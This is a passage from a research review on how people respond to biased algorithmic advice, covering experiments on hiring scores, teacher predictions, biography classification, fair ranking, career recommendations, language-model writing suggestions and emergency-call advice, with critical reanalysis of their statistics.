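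Most of the German participants did not report the bias, although as a group they removed about half of it. The evidence that prejudice makes people follow biased advice is weaker, because it comes mainly from one Dutch experiment, and a larger one with civil servants did not show the same pattern.

### A penalty for Turkish applicants

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 German speakers to try out what looked like a hiring algorithm. Each person screened applicants for two posts, an AI manager and a software developer, in random order. For each post they saw eight men, with a photo, name, age, degrees and previous positions. Each man had a score from 0 to 100 on a slider, which participants could move. Names and photos presented five of the men as German, two as Turkish and one as neither.

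The researchers created pairs of equally qualified applicants. Sometimes the two differed only in that one man's job title used the German word "Leiter" and the other's used "Manager". Each Turkish applicant had a German counterpart. Half of the participants saw fair scores, which differed by at most 2% within a pair. The other half saw scores that put each Turkish applicant 10% below his counterpart.

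After adjusting the scores, participants waited three seconds while the software supposedly worked out a shortlist of two. The researchers had fixed the shortlist in advance, and the biased version never included a Turkish applicant. Participants could not change the names on the shortlist, but they could say they were satisfied with it or pick one of nine factors that should count for more, such as previous experience or applicants "from different backgrounds".

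The experiment therefore measured reliance by how far participants moved the scores and whether they accepted the shortlist. It can't provide selection rates, because participants didn't select candidates.

The participants were mostly laypeople. Their average age was 31, nearly half were students and 78.5% had no experience in human resources.

### How much of the penalty people removed

People who saw biased scores moved the sliders by an average of 11.8 points per applicant, compared with 9.5 in the control group. (The paper describes this measure as a sum over all eight applicants, but its figures for individual applicants fit only an average.) The difference was statistically significant (p = .005) but small, accounting for about 1.6% of the variation (partial eta squared = .016).

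The job affected how much participants changed the scores they were shown about as much as the bias did. They changed scores by 11.9 points for the manager post and 9.3 for the developer post. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that participants knew less about what a software developer's job requires and so stayed closer to the score shown.

The measure of editing counts changes in either direction, so more editing doesn't necessarily mean less bias. The average corrections for each applicant show the direction. Compared with the control group, people who saw biased scores raised the Turkish applicants' scores by an extra 1.9 points and lowered their German counterparts' by an extra 2.3, narrowing the gap by 4.2 points. Judging by the largest corrections, these applicants started at roughly 70 to 90 points, so the 10% penalty was about eight points, and participants removed about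 half of it.

The paper doesn't report that figure, and the results behind it varied a lot. Participants removed more than half of the penalty in the pair with the higher scores, but only about a third in the other pair, almost entirely by lowering the German applicant's score. They also lowered the scores of applicants the penalty had nothing to do with. For the manager post, one German applicant from an all-German pair lost 14 points in the biased group and only 7.7 in the control group. Some of the extra editing may therefore reflect general distrust of the scores.

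When only half of a biased penalty is corrected, the remaining half can still decide who advances. Suppose the tool scores a German applicant at 84 and an equally qualified Turkish applicant at 76. The average correction brings the scores to about 82 and 78, so a cut-off of 80 still removes only the Turkish applicant.

Measured as weight of advice, about 0.5 of the bias carried over into participants' judgments, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 for severe bias in the University of Washington experiment. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the German one made correction easier in at least two ways. Participants could see two nearly identical careers with different scores, and they could raise one applicant's score without taking a place from another, which a recruiter with a fixed number of interviews can't do.

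The time people had to decide may also have mattered. The Washington participants had four minutes per job. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10.

### Who reported the bias

At the end, the researchers asked participants, "Were the algorithm decisions biased in favor of German applicants?" In the group with biased scores, 54 of 130 people (about 41%) said yes, compared with 15 of 130 (about 12%) in the control group, where the scores were fair. The difference between the groups was moderately large (Cramér's V = .34, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

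The control group's answers suggest that fewer than 41% really detected the bias. If 12% of the biased group would have said yes whatever they saw, the share who detected it was about a third. The question may also have prompted people to think of bias, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach acknowledge that some may have said yes because it seemed the right thing to say. But they also point out that people may see unequal treatment without calling it bias, which would make the true figure higher.

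Among participants who saw biased scores, those who edited the scores more were not significantly more likely to report the bias, either for the manager post (p = .52) or for the developer post (p = .54). The researchers suggest that people may have corrected individual scores that didn't match the qualifications without seeing the pattern. That possibility should concern employers, because a recruiter who did this would have no reason to tell anyone that the tool is biased, and it would go on producing biased scores for colleagues who check less carefully.

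### Why the link with noticing doesn't establish a cause

Participants who were dissatisfied with the shortlist were more likely to report the bias. In one round, 43 of the 83 dissatisfied participants in the biased group reported it (52%), compared with 11 of the 47 satisfied ones (23%). In the other round, the figures were 55% and 25%. The association was moderate in both rounds (Cramér's V of .28 and .30).

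The data can't establish the conclusion in the paper's abstract that reduced reliance "led to the increased noticing of the bias". The researchers asked about bias only once, at the end, so nobody knows whether participants noticed it while moving the sliders, looking at the shortlist or reading the question. People may have rejected the shortlist because they had noticed the bias. Or they may have disliked it for another reason and then noticed the bias while reading the list of factors, which mentioned applicants' backgrounds. Careful readers might also reject the shortlist and notice the bias without either causing the other. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to control one of the two steps, for example by telling a random half of the participants about the bias before they see the scores.

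This also weakens the suggestion by Wilson and colleagues, who cite the German work, that people resist stereotypical bias because they notice it. The shortlist result fits that suggestion, but the only measure of what people did to the scores was not linked to whether they noticed the bias.

The shortlist measure has other weaknesses. Sixty percent of responses in the biased group expressed dissatisfaction, but so did 50% in the control group, where there was no penalty to object to. Of the 286 dissatisfied responses across both groups, 101 said the shortlist needed more experienced applicants, the most common complaint, and only 44 asked for applicants from different backgrounds. The statistical test also treats each person's answers in the two rounds as independent, so its result (p = .022) overstates the strength of the evidence.

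### Seeing a pattern and seeing a mistake

American research on facial recognition supports the finding that most people miss a systematic bias. Chen, Sundar and Jang ran three experiments with 769 people and a prototype system that reads emotions from faces, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Some participants saw training pictures in which the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black. Most of them said they had not noticed any unequal treatment of racial groups.

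Participants became suspicious when the system made visible mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading White people's correctly. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) concludes that users rely on an AI's performance to judge whether it is biased.

That is a problem for hiring, because recruiters rarely see a mistake as clear as a smiling face labeled sad. They can't tell just by looking at a resume that it deserved a score of 84 instead of 76. In the German experiment, participants could compare each Turkish applicant with an equally qualified German one. Real applicant pools seldom contain such pairs, so the German detection rate may be higher than an employer should expect.

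In the third Penn State experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and White participants, Black participants were more likely to identify the racial bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. A hiring team that includes people from the affected group might therefore notice more bias, although the experiment used faces rather than resumes.

### Did prejudiced participants notice less?

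Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also measured participants' negative and positive feelings toward Turkish people and their views about Turkish men as managers. They expected participants with worse attitudes to miss the bias and leave the biased scores unchanged.

People with more negative feelings were less likely to report a bias. Each additional point on the five-point scale doubled the odds of saying they hadn't noticed one (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 3.09). However, negative feelings explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. The statistical model classified 73.5% of participants correctly, which is no better than guessing that everyone would say they hadn't noticed a bias, since 73.5% of them said so.

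The analysis covered all 260 participants, including the 130 who saw fair scores and for whom "no" was the right answer. Part of the association could therefore arise because prejudiced people are less willing to say that anything is biased against Turkish applicants. Analyzing only the participants who saw biased scores would answer the question more directly.

The evidence that prejudice affected editing is even weaker. Only one of the six correlations between attitudes and the amount of editing was significant. People with warmer feelings toward Turkish people made more changes for the manager post (r = −.156, p = .012; higher scores mean fewer positive feelings). This correlation accounts for about 2.4% of the variation in editing. If there were no real effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about one time in four. The p-value is also consistent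 with a correlation calculated across the full sample, not just the people who saw biased scores.

The measure is also poorly suited to the question because it adds up changes in both directions, so a participant who lowered the Turkish applicants further would count as relying less on the algorithm. A better test would measure how much of the ten-percent penalty each person removed and whether prejudiced people removed less. The researchers conclude that they found evidence of selective adherence, but on these results it is only a possibility.

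### Predictions about Dutch teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) proposed selective adherence in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* and tested it more directly. The final version of the paper has three experiments, all about decisions on schoolteachers' employment. An early preprint had only the first two, so summaries based on it omit the third, whose result complicates the findings.

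The experiment with 605 Dutch participants tested for automation bias, which would lead people to follow an algorithm more often than a human expert. Participants read a prediction of how teachers would perform, alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some were given an algorithm's prediction, and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more often.

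This result means that people gave the algorithm no more authority than an expert, but they could still have relied too much on both. A school that replaced its expert with an equally inaccurate algorithm would probably make about as many mistakes as before. A school that had worked without predictions might make more, but we can't tell by comparing two advisers.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with 904 people. For some participants, the teacher with the low prediction belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and for others, to the majority. Participants followed the low prediction more often when it concerned the minority teacher, a pattern called selective adherence.

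The source of the advice again made no significant difference. People also followed the human expert's advice selectively, so the bias seems to come from how people take advice in general. This matters for the argument that algorithms will neutralise human prejudice, because reviewers who follow advice selectively can turn even a balanced tool's errors into unequal decisions.

### The test with civil servants

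Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then ran the same design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who are much more like the people who use such tools in government. They again found no sign of automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either.

None of the three experiments found extra deference to algorithms. Selective adherence appeared in one experiment but not in a later one with a larger sample. The larger sample was probably big enough to detect an effect of the same size, but the researchers could have missed a smaller one.

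The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this explains the result, because the scandal made civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. They also regard the scandal as an example of the behaviour they had found among the earlier participants.

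The explanation is plausible but untested. The civil servants differed from the earlier participants in occupation as well as in when they took part, and no comparable group of civil servants did the task before the scandal. Their professional training might already have made them more even-handed before then. They might also have guessed the purpose of a question about an algorithm and a minority teacher, and answered more carefully than they would at work. The earlier result might also have been due to chance.

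If awareness was the cause, training or warnings might help employers, at least until the memory of the scandal fades. If the civil servants were careful only because they knew researchers were watching, employers would see little benefit.

The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* offers limited support for the idea that attention to discrimination can shift. In its preregistered survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in several European countries, respondents who first thought about decisions by AI became more concerned about discrimination by human recruiters. Those who first thought about human recruiters discriminating became less concerned about AI. Reminding people of discrimination can therefore make a tool look better by comparison instead of making them more wary of it. However, the survey measured only concern,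 and people who express concern may still follow a recommendation.

While their teacher paper was still under review, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat proposed a follow-up in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* They planned to repeat the experiment and make a random group of participants accountable before they decided. They expected accountability to reduce selective adherence, as it has reduced other biases in psychological research. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the scandal explanation, because the accountable and unaccountable groups would otherwise be alike.

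### Which theory fits the results

Automation bias and selective adherence are often mentioned together, but they predict different things.

| Comparison | Automation bias predicts | Selective adherence predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prediction from an algorithm or a human expert | People follow the algorithm more | No particular difference | No significant difference in any of the three Dutch experiments |
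| A low prediction for a minority or a majority teacher | People follow both equally | People follow it more for the minority teacher | More for the minority teacher among 904 participants; no such pattern among 1,345 civil servants |
| Scores that penalise Turkish applicants | Most of the penalty survives, whoever reviews it | The penalty survives mainly when prejudiced people review it | About half survived in the German experiment, with weak links to attitudes |
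| Recommendations for or against White candidates | People follow both equally | People follow the ones that fit the stereotype more | About equal in the University of Washington experiment |

Neither theory explains every result. The Dutch comparison of advisers is evidence against automation bias if the term means a special deference to machines. If it just means using a tool's output in place of one's own checking, the German and Washington results fit it reasonably well, since much of the bias carried over into people's decisions in both. One result clearly supports selective adherence, but the civil servants' even-handedness and the strong effect of counter-stereotypical advice in Washington go against it.

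The results for the teachers and the Washington candidates may differ because the tasks did. The Dutch participants had evidence that contradicted the prediction, so they had to decide which to believe, and a stereotype could sway that decision. The Washington candidates were equally qualified, so nothing contradicted the recommendation. If so, selective adherence would matter most when a tool is visibly wrong about someone, which is when an employer is counting on the reviewer to step in. This is a guess, because no experiment described here varied both the strength of the contrary evidence and the group that the advice harmed.

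### Human advice and AI advice

The Washington experiment left open whether people would have followed a human adviser just as closely. The Dutch result suggests that they would, and so does newer work. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, re-examines data from an experiment that gave people equivalent advice under a human or an AI label. People changed their minds by similar amounts under either label. *What's the Difference?* reports a similar result for advice labelled as coming from an AI or from peers, once people had decided to heed it.

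Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022), however, found that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments much more than those of human experts, even when told that the algorithm did no better than laypeople.

Changing only the label isolates the effect of the source, but it leaves out much of what separates AI advice from human advice at work. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* cautions that a human adviser selected to resemble the AI is not a typical human adviser. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that it is too early to rule out automation bias, because people could come to trust algorithms more with repeated use, which a one-off experiment can't capture.

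### Agreement without a stereotype

People also favour advice that matches their own view of a case, even when no social group is involved. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested this with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgment. Adding explanations did not affect their trust.

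This behaviour looks like selective adherence, but it need not involve prejudice. It is sensible for an officer to follow advice because it matches a sound reading of the situation, or for a recruiter to accept a low score after seeing that the applicant lacks a licence. To show that a stereotype influenced the decision, researchers have to keep the case the same and change only the person's group, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did with the teachers.

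Even without prejudice, the habit limits what a tool can add. *What's the Difference?* cites research in which advice that matched people's initial judgment raised their certainty more than advice that contradicted it, so agreement can make people surer of a mistaken first impression. For the police, *‘Just like I thought’* concludes that officers who use their own judgment may correct a faulty recommendation, but may also reject a fair one that conflicts with a bias of their own. A company that buys an unbiased screening tool to counter its recruiters' preferences could have the same problem, since recruiters would be most likely to overrule the tool when it disagreed with them.

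## Experiments with trained models and rebalanced candidate lists

Wilson and colleagues scripted their recommendations for candidates who were about equally qualified. Deciding whether to follow a working tool is harder, because its recommendations may be biased but usually also help identify who can do the job. To study this trade-off, researchers need a model that makes its own predictions and candidates for whom there is a right answer.

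In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) used real biographies to test how two trained models affected people's hiring choices. People chose more accurately with either model, but their choices showed much larger gender gaps with one than with the other. Other researchers have tried to reduce bias by changing how many women appear on a candidate list or how high they rank. These changes helped for some jobs and did little for others.

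### Telling surgeons from physicians

The researchers collected 397,907 professional biographies from the web, each beginning with a sentence that gave the person's occupation. They removed that sentence and the names, and asked people to work out the occupation from the rest.

Each participant saw eight biographies and had to pick the four that belonged to a target occupation. Someone looking for surgeons, for example, saw four surgeons and four physicians. The other pairs were attorneys and paralegals, and professors and teachers. Each of the six occupations was the target in one task. Each group of four had two men and two women, and the biographies kept pronouns such as "she".

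The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of three models:

- A random model picked four biographies by coin flip.
- A bag-of-words model added up evidence from individual words, ignoring their order.
- A small neural network combined the same kind of evidence in ways that are harder to trace.

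Every group judged the same lists, and the screen looked the same whichever model was used. Participants were told in the instructions that they could disregard the AI.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by the true positive rate, which here is the share of people in the target occupation whom the participant picked. Guessing gives 50%. They measured gender bias as the difference between the rates for women and men:

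$$\text{gender gap} = \text{TPR}_{\text{women}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men}}$$

If participants pick 58% of the female surgeons and 64% of the male ones, the gap is −6 percentage points, a bias towards men.

### Two accurate models with different effects

Averaged over the six tasks, people working alone had a true positive rate of about 58%. The neural network reached 85% and the bag-of-words model 83%. People advised by the neural network reached 66%, and those advised by the bag-of-words model reached 72%. Both groups improved, but both would have done better by copying the model.

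The next table gives the gender gaps, in percentage points, for the four tasks in which people or a trained model showed a significant gap. A dagger marks a gap that differs significantly from zero.

| Target | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Bag-of-words alone | People with bag-of-words | People with random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9† | +11† | +3 | +23† | +15† | +7 |
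| Physician | −2 | +9† | 0 | +5 | +6 | 0 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7† | −3 | −16† | −16† | −13† |
| Teacher | +10† | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 | +3 |

People advised by the neural network had smaller gaps than the network itself in all four tasks, and none of their gaps was significant. People advised by the bag-of-words model were less biased than the model for paralegals and equally biased for surgeons. They were slightly more biased for physicians and teachers, but neither of those gaps was significant. They had larger gaps than people working alone for paralegals and surgeons.

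Peng and colleagues' figures show that the neural network had significant gaps in three of the six tasks, although they call it unbiased and write that it removed people's own biases.

The gaps are also imprecise. Each condition included about 400 women and 400 men from the target occupation, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly six points, and the difference between two conditions has a margin of roughly nine. The fall from 9 to 3 points for paralegals could therefore be chance. The random model chose by coin flip and so did not favour male surgeons, yet people who received its recommendations still had a gap of 13 points in men's favour. Some of the 16-point gap with the bag-of-words model may therefore not have come from that model's bias.

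The contrast between the two trained models is more reliable. The gaps in people's selections differed by 12 points for paralegals and 13 for surgeons depending on which model advised them. The models were almost equally accurate, so an employer comparing two screening tools would learn little about this difference from their accuracy scores.

### Which mistakes people accepted

When the bag-of-words model was wrong about a biography, people's choices matched its mistake 76% of the time on average. For the neural network, the figure was 62%, the same as for the coin flips. By a measure called weight of advice, people also moved about 0.55 of the way from their unaided accuracy to the bag-of-words model's, but only 0.3 of the way to the neural network's.

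Peng and colleagues suggest that people followed the bag-of-words model because its reasoning was easier to understand. But participants saw only labels beside eight biographies, which gave them little evidence of how the model worked.

Another possibility is that the bag-of-words model made the mistakes people would have made anyway. For example, a physician's biography that mentions the operating room might mislead both people and the model. The researchers checked whether unaided choices resembled one model's more than the other's and found no significant difference, but they compared all decisions, not just those the models got wrong. They released their data, so other researchers could test this possibility by looking at how unaided people judged the biographies each model misclassified.

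### How following better advice can widen a gap

The surgeon task shows why a sensible reviewer might pass on a model's bias. These rates follow from the reported accuracy and gaps:

| | Male surgeons picked | Female surgeons picked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 64% | 58% | .91 |
| Bag-of-words model alone | 90% | 74% | .82 |
| People with the model | 82% | 66% | .80 |

The model was better than unaided people at recognising surgeons of either sex, so participants who wanted as many correct answers as possible were right to follow it. Following it raised female surgeons' chance of being picked by 8 percentage points and male surgeons' by 18. The gap between men and women widened because the model's advantage over people was larger for men.

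If people follow a model equally closely for both sexes, the weight of advice also predicts how far their gender gap moves towards the model's. This shift can happen without anyone being prejudiced or even careless. A weight of 0.55 predicts gaps of about +17 points for paralegals and −12 for surgeons. The observed gaps were +15 and −16, close to the predictions given the margins of error.

The task had a place for every qualified person, so women fared better than they often would in hiring. When ten good surgeons compete for four interviews, a tool that identifies the men more reliably than the women gives men places that women would otherwise have had. Female surgeons could then be worse off than with an unaided reviewer, even though the tool identifies them more accurately than the reviewer does.

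A reviewer who knew about the gap could keep most of the benefit by generally accepting the model's advice but rereading the biographies of women it rejected as surgeons and men it rejected as paralegals. An employer could test the tool on past applications to find where its mistakes are concentrated, then tell its reviewers.

### Changing how many women are on the list

A platform can also try to reduce bias through its influence over reviewers. LinkedIn, for instance, adjusted its recruiter search so that each page of results had the same share of women as the full set of profiles that fitted the search. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether changing the makeup of a list is enough to change who gets chosen.

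The researchers wrote eight fictional profiles for each of 14 professions and assigned male or female names and pronouns at random. Participants ranked the four candidates they would recommend to a friend. For each profession, three separate groups of 100 people saw lists that were 25%, 50% or 75% female. The researchers set these proportions themselves, as software could by screening applicants beforehand, and no AI made recommendations.

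With a balanced list, the researchers found no significant gender bias in ten professions. Women make up 3.5% of American plumbers and 5.3% of orthopaedic surgeons, but participants gave women 50% and 47% of the places. An employer with few female applicants couldn't produce a balanced list, though.

In the other four professions, people's preferences affected the result:

| Profession | Women's share of choices from a balanced list | Impact ratio for the less-chosen sex |
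|---|---|---|
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 60% | .67 |
| Nanny | 58% | .72 |
| Urologist | 47% | .89 |
| Dermatologist | 45% | .82 |

The preference for female gynaecologists and nannies came mainly from female participants, and it persisted whether women made up a quarter or three-quarters of the list. In some other professions, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out. A balanced average could therefore hide a bias that would affect an employer whose reviewers are mostly of one sex.

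Peng and colleagues also report that bias disappeared when they looked only at each participant's first choice, and suggest that people judge their top candidate more objectively. The evidence for this is weak, because women received 59% of first choices for gynaecologist, almost the same as their 60% of all four choices. The bias was no longer statistically significant mainly because there were only a quarter as many choices to analyse.

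### Moving women up the ranking

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju kept the same candidates on each list and changed only their order. They took workers' records from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help for odd jobs, and gave the workers new names. They then asked 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk to choose four workers for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping.

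Each list showed seven men and three women, with each candidate's number of completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, which mostly put women in the bottom half, and others saw a random order. A third group saw an order adjusted by a fairness algorithm, with women in second, fourth and sixth place. The instructions said that the ranking reflected how likely each candidate was to do the job successfully, so participants had a reason to take it seriously.

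The table gives women's share of all four choices, with their share of first choices in brackets. A share of 30% would match their share of the list.

| Job | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Adjusted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 23.3% (10.3%) | 27.3% (22.0%) | 28.5% (27.7%) |
| Event staffing | 29.9% (15.6%) | 30.5% (22.3%) | 32.4% (28.7%) |
| Shopping | 28.5% (20.7%) | 31.3% (24.5%) | 32.9% (27.8%) |

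The adjustment helped women in every job, mostly by making them a first choice more often. The benefit is large if an employer hires one person and smaller if it interviews four. For moving assistance, the impact ratio for women over four choices rose from .71 to .93. For the other two jobs, the ratio was already above .9.

Random order produced much of the same improvement, so some of the benefit came from removing an order that put women near the bottom. However, a random order also discards any useful information in the ranking.

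One can use these figures to compare how strongly harmful and corrective rankings affect choices. Women filled about 8% of the top four places in TaskRabbit's order and 50% in the adjusted one. If choices from the random order approximate what people would choose unaided, TaskRabbit's order had a weight of 0.21 for moving assistance, 0.03 for event staffing and 0.12 for shopping, compared with 0.05, 0.10 and 0.09 for the adjusted order. The harmful ranking may have had more influence for moving assistance, the most stereotypically male of the three jobs, but the differences are within the margin of error. Both rankings had far less influence than the ticks and crosses in the Washington experiment.

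### When people overrode the order

Participants in the TaskRabbit experiment could see each worker's record and used it when choosing. In one set of candidates, the women's records were generally better than the men's, but TaskRabbit's order put the women sixth, eighth and tenth. Participants still gave women 41% to 49% of their choices from that set, depending on the job. Moving the women up the list made little difference.

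This is some of the clearest evidence that reviewers can correct a skewed ranking. But the TaskRabbit workers' strengths were easy to compare, because each record consisted of three numbers. Some participants may also have picked women to balance their selections. In a sample of written explanations, about 12% said they had tried to choose equal numbers of men and women, and a few described favouring one sex for one job and making up for it in another.

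In a different set, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men. For moving assistance, the adjusted order raised the women's share of choices only from 16.5% to 18.4%. When the sexes were swapped, so that three men had those same weak records among seven women, the adjustment raised the men's share from 15.3% to 23.3%. With records and positions held constant, people accepted inexperienced men being moved up the list more readily than inexperienced women.

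Sühr and colleagues conclude that employers' preferences weaken fair ranking in jobs such as moving. The comparison supports this conclusion, but it had about 60 participants per condition, and the analysis of all the data found no significant difference in how the adjustment worked for men and women. Overall, women gained most in moving assistance, where they had started furthest behind, which is evidence against this conclusion.

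### Students who preferred the gendered version

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, studied people receiving advice about their own careers. They built two systems that recommended college majors from a person's interests, using data on what 16,619 Facebook users had liked. The gender-aware version based its recommendations on people of the student's own sex. In the debiased version, the researchers represented each user as a list of numbers, *p*, found the direction *v* that separates the average woman from the average man, and subtracted that part:

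$$p' = p - (p \cdot v)\,v$$

The gender-aware version recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. The debiased version recommended computer science to men and women about equally often.

Each of 202 students used one version and said whether they would consider the three majors it suggested. Yes counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and no as 0. The gender-aware version scored .372, significantly higher than the debiased version's .279. Students were least willing to consider majors they thought the other sex dominated (.23, compared with .364 for majors they associated with their own sex).

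Wang and colleagues conclude that a fair system may fail because of users' own biases, and the students' reluctance to enter fields dominated by the other sex supports this. But the researchers also removed a term that favours popular majors from the debiased system, so its suggestions may have appealed less because they were more obscure. Both systems also predicted students' majors poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how highly they ranked a person's actual major among their top ten suggestions, the debiased version scored .010 and the gender-aware version .005. In addition, 82% of the students had already settled on a major.

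People choosing their own careers also have reasons that recruiters don't, such as expecting discrimination in a field dominated by the other sex. The result is therefore better evidence about the advice people want for themselves than about whether recruiters would accept a debiased shortlist.

### Corrective suggestions from language models

The models in these experiments are much simpler than the ones employers now use. The closest counterpart with a language model is about writing instead of hiring. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024; final version 2026), 414 people wrote short stories on their phones. Most saw next-word suggestions from Meta's Llama 2, which the researchers had instructed to follow or contradict a stereotype, for example by making a doctor a man or a woman.

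Without suggestions, people wrote 6.3 male doctors for every female one. When the model always suggested a woman, the ratio fell to 1.2. For presidents it fell from 14.7 to 2.4, and for detectives from 6.4 to 1.4. People rejected suggestions more often when they contradicted the stereotype.

The weights don't clearly show that people resist corrective advice more than harmful advice. Among detectives whose sex the writer specified, 13% were women when writers had no suggestions, 42% when the suggestions were of women and 9% when they were of men. Both kinds of suggestion therefore moved writers about a third of the way towards the advice. For presidents, the stereotypical suggestions had more weight, and for doctors the corrective ones did. The stereotypical figures are very uncertain because people write few women even without suggestions, which leaves little room for a further reduction.

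The existing imbalance makes an ordinary "fair" model less effective than it sounds. About 26% of American detectives are women, but Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested women at that rate, only about 18% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. The model would have to suggest women 52% of the time to reach 26%. An employer that wanted balanced shortlists from biased reviewers would face the same problem and might have to skew its recommendations deliberately, which would be harder to defend than using a neutral tool.

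Reviewers also differ in which advice they accept. In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) studied whether people rely more on an AI whose gender bias matches their own. Baumler and Daumé report that people in the study whose unaided decisions were more gender-biased relied more on a gendered AI than on an ungendered one. If that holds in hiring, a tool meant to correct bias would have the least effect on the most biased reviewers.

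The direction of the needed correction can also depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model given identical resumes with male and female names was more likely to hire the women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. A reviewer who leaned against the model's preference for hiring women but accepted its salary figures would reduce women's chances of being hired and still pay them less.

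## Presenting the same biased advice differently: emergency calls, diagnoses and explanations

An employer that buys a screening tool usually can't retrain its model but may be able to choose how recruiters see the output. The same assessment could appear as an instruction to reject an applicant or as a note that the resume mentions no licence, with or without an explanation.

Most experiments on how biased advice is presented come from medicine. In one, the advice skewed people's decisions when it was phrased as an instruction, but had no detectable effect when it only described a risk. Explaining the advice can change how often people follow it, but has mostly failed to help them recognise when it is wrong.

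### Recommendations and flags in emergency calls

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health crisis, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or White and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

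The advice came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers trained further on their own examples. Training on only 2,000 short sentences made the model suggest calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. A second version suggested calling the police equally often for every group.

Some participants saw a prescriptive recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw a descriptive flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the first group saw a recommendation to send it and the second group saw no flag.

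The table gives the odds of calling the police for Black men relative to White men, and for Muslim men relative to men with no religion mentioned in the summary. A value of 1 means equal treatment, and a dagger marks a significant difference.

| Advice | Clinicians, non-experts | Black men: clinicians | Black men: non-experts | Muslim men: clinicians | Muslim men: non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
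| None | 102, 108 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 87, 114 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 90, 103 | 1.54† | 1.55† | 1.49† | 1.72† |
| Unbiased flag | 80, 94 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 79, 97 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Without advice, participants showed no significant bias. With biased recommendations, the odds of a police call were about 50% higher for Black men and 49% to 72% higher for Muslim men. For example, if participants called the police on 40% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 51% of Black men. Clinicians were about as susceptible as non-experts. With biased flags, none of the differences was significant.

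That contrast doesn't by itself prove that the form of the advice mattered, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another can differ by chance. Judging by the published margins of error, the gap between recommendations and flags is too large to be chance for Muslim men, but not for Black men in either sample alone.

The evidence is stronger that people followed recommendations more than flags. Among participants advised by the biased model, a recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that they would call by 2.82 for clinicians and 3.82 for non-experts. A flag multiplied the odds by 0.87 and 0.99 respectively, so flags had no detectable influence.

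One weakness of the experiment is that the summaries stated each man's race outright, which may have made participants more careful than they would be on a real call. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that subtler cues might have revealed a bias in the unaided decisions. They also discarded 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, whom they recruited partly through social media, compared with 15 from clinicians. Some non-experts may have taken part more than once without being detected, although the clinicians' results don't depend on them.

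### Why a flag might leave room for judgment

A recommendation to call the police already answers the question put to the participant, who only has to accept or reject it. With a flag, the participant still has to decide whether the man is likely to become violent, and the call summary contains evidence about that. Adam and colleagues describe this as leeway for people to use their own judgment.

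They didn't test that explanation, and a simpler one is that the flag may have been easier to ignore. People who saw recommendations got a message on every call, while people who saw flags got one only when the model predicted a risk of violence. Labeling the other calls "low risk of violence" would have made the comparison cleaner.

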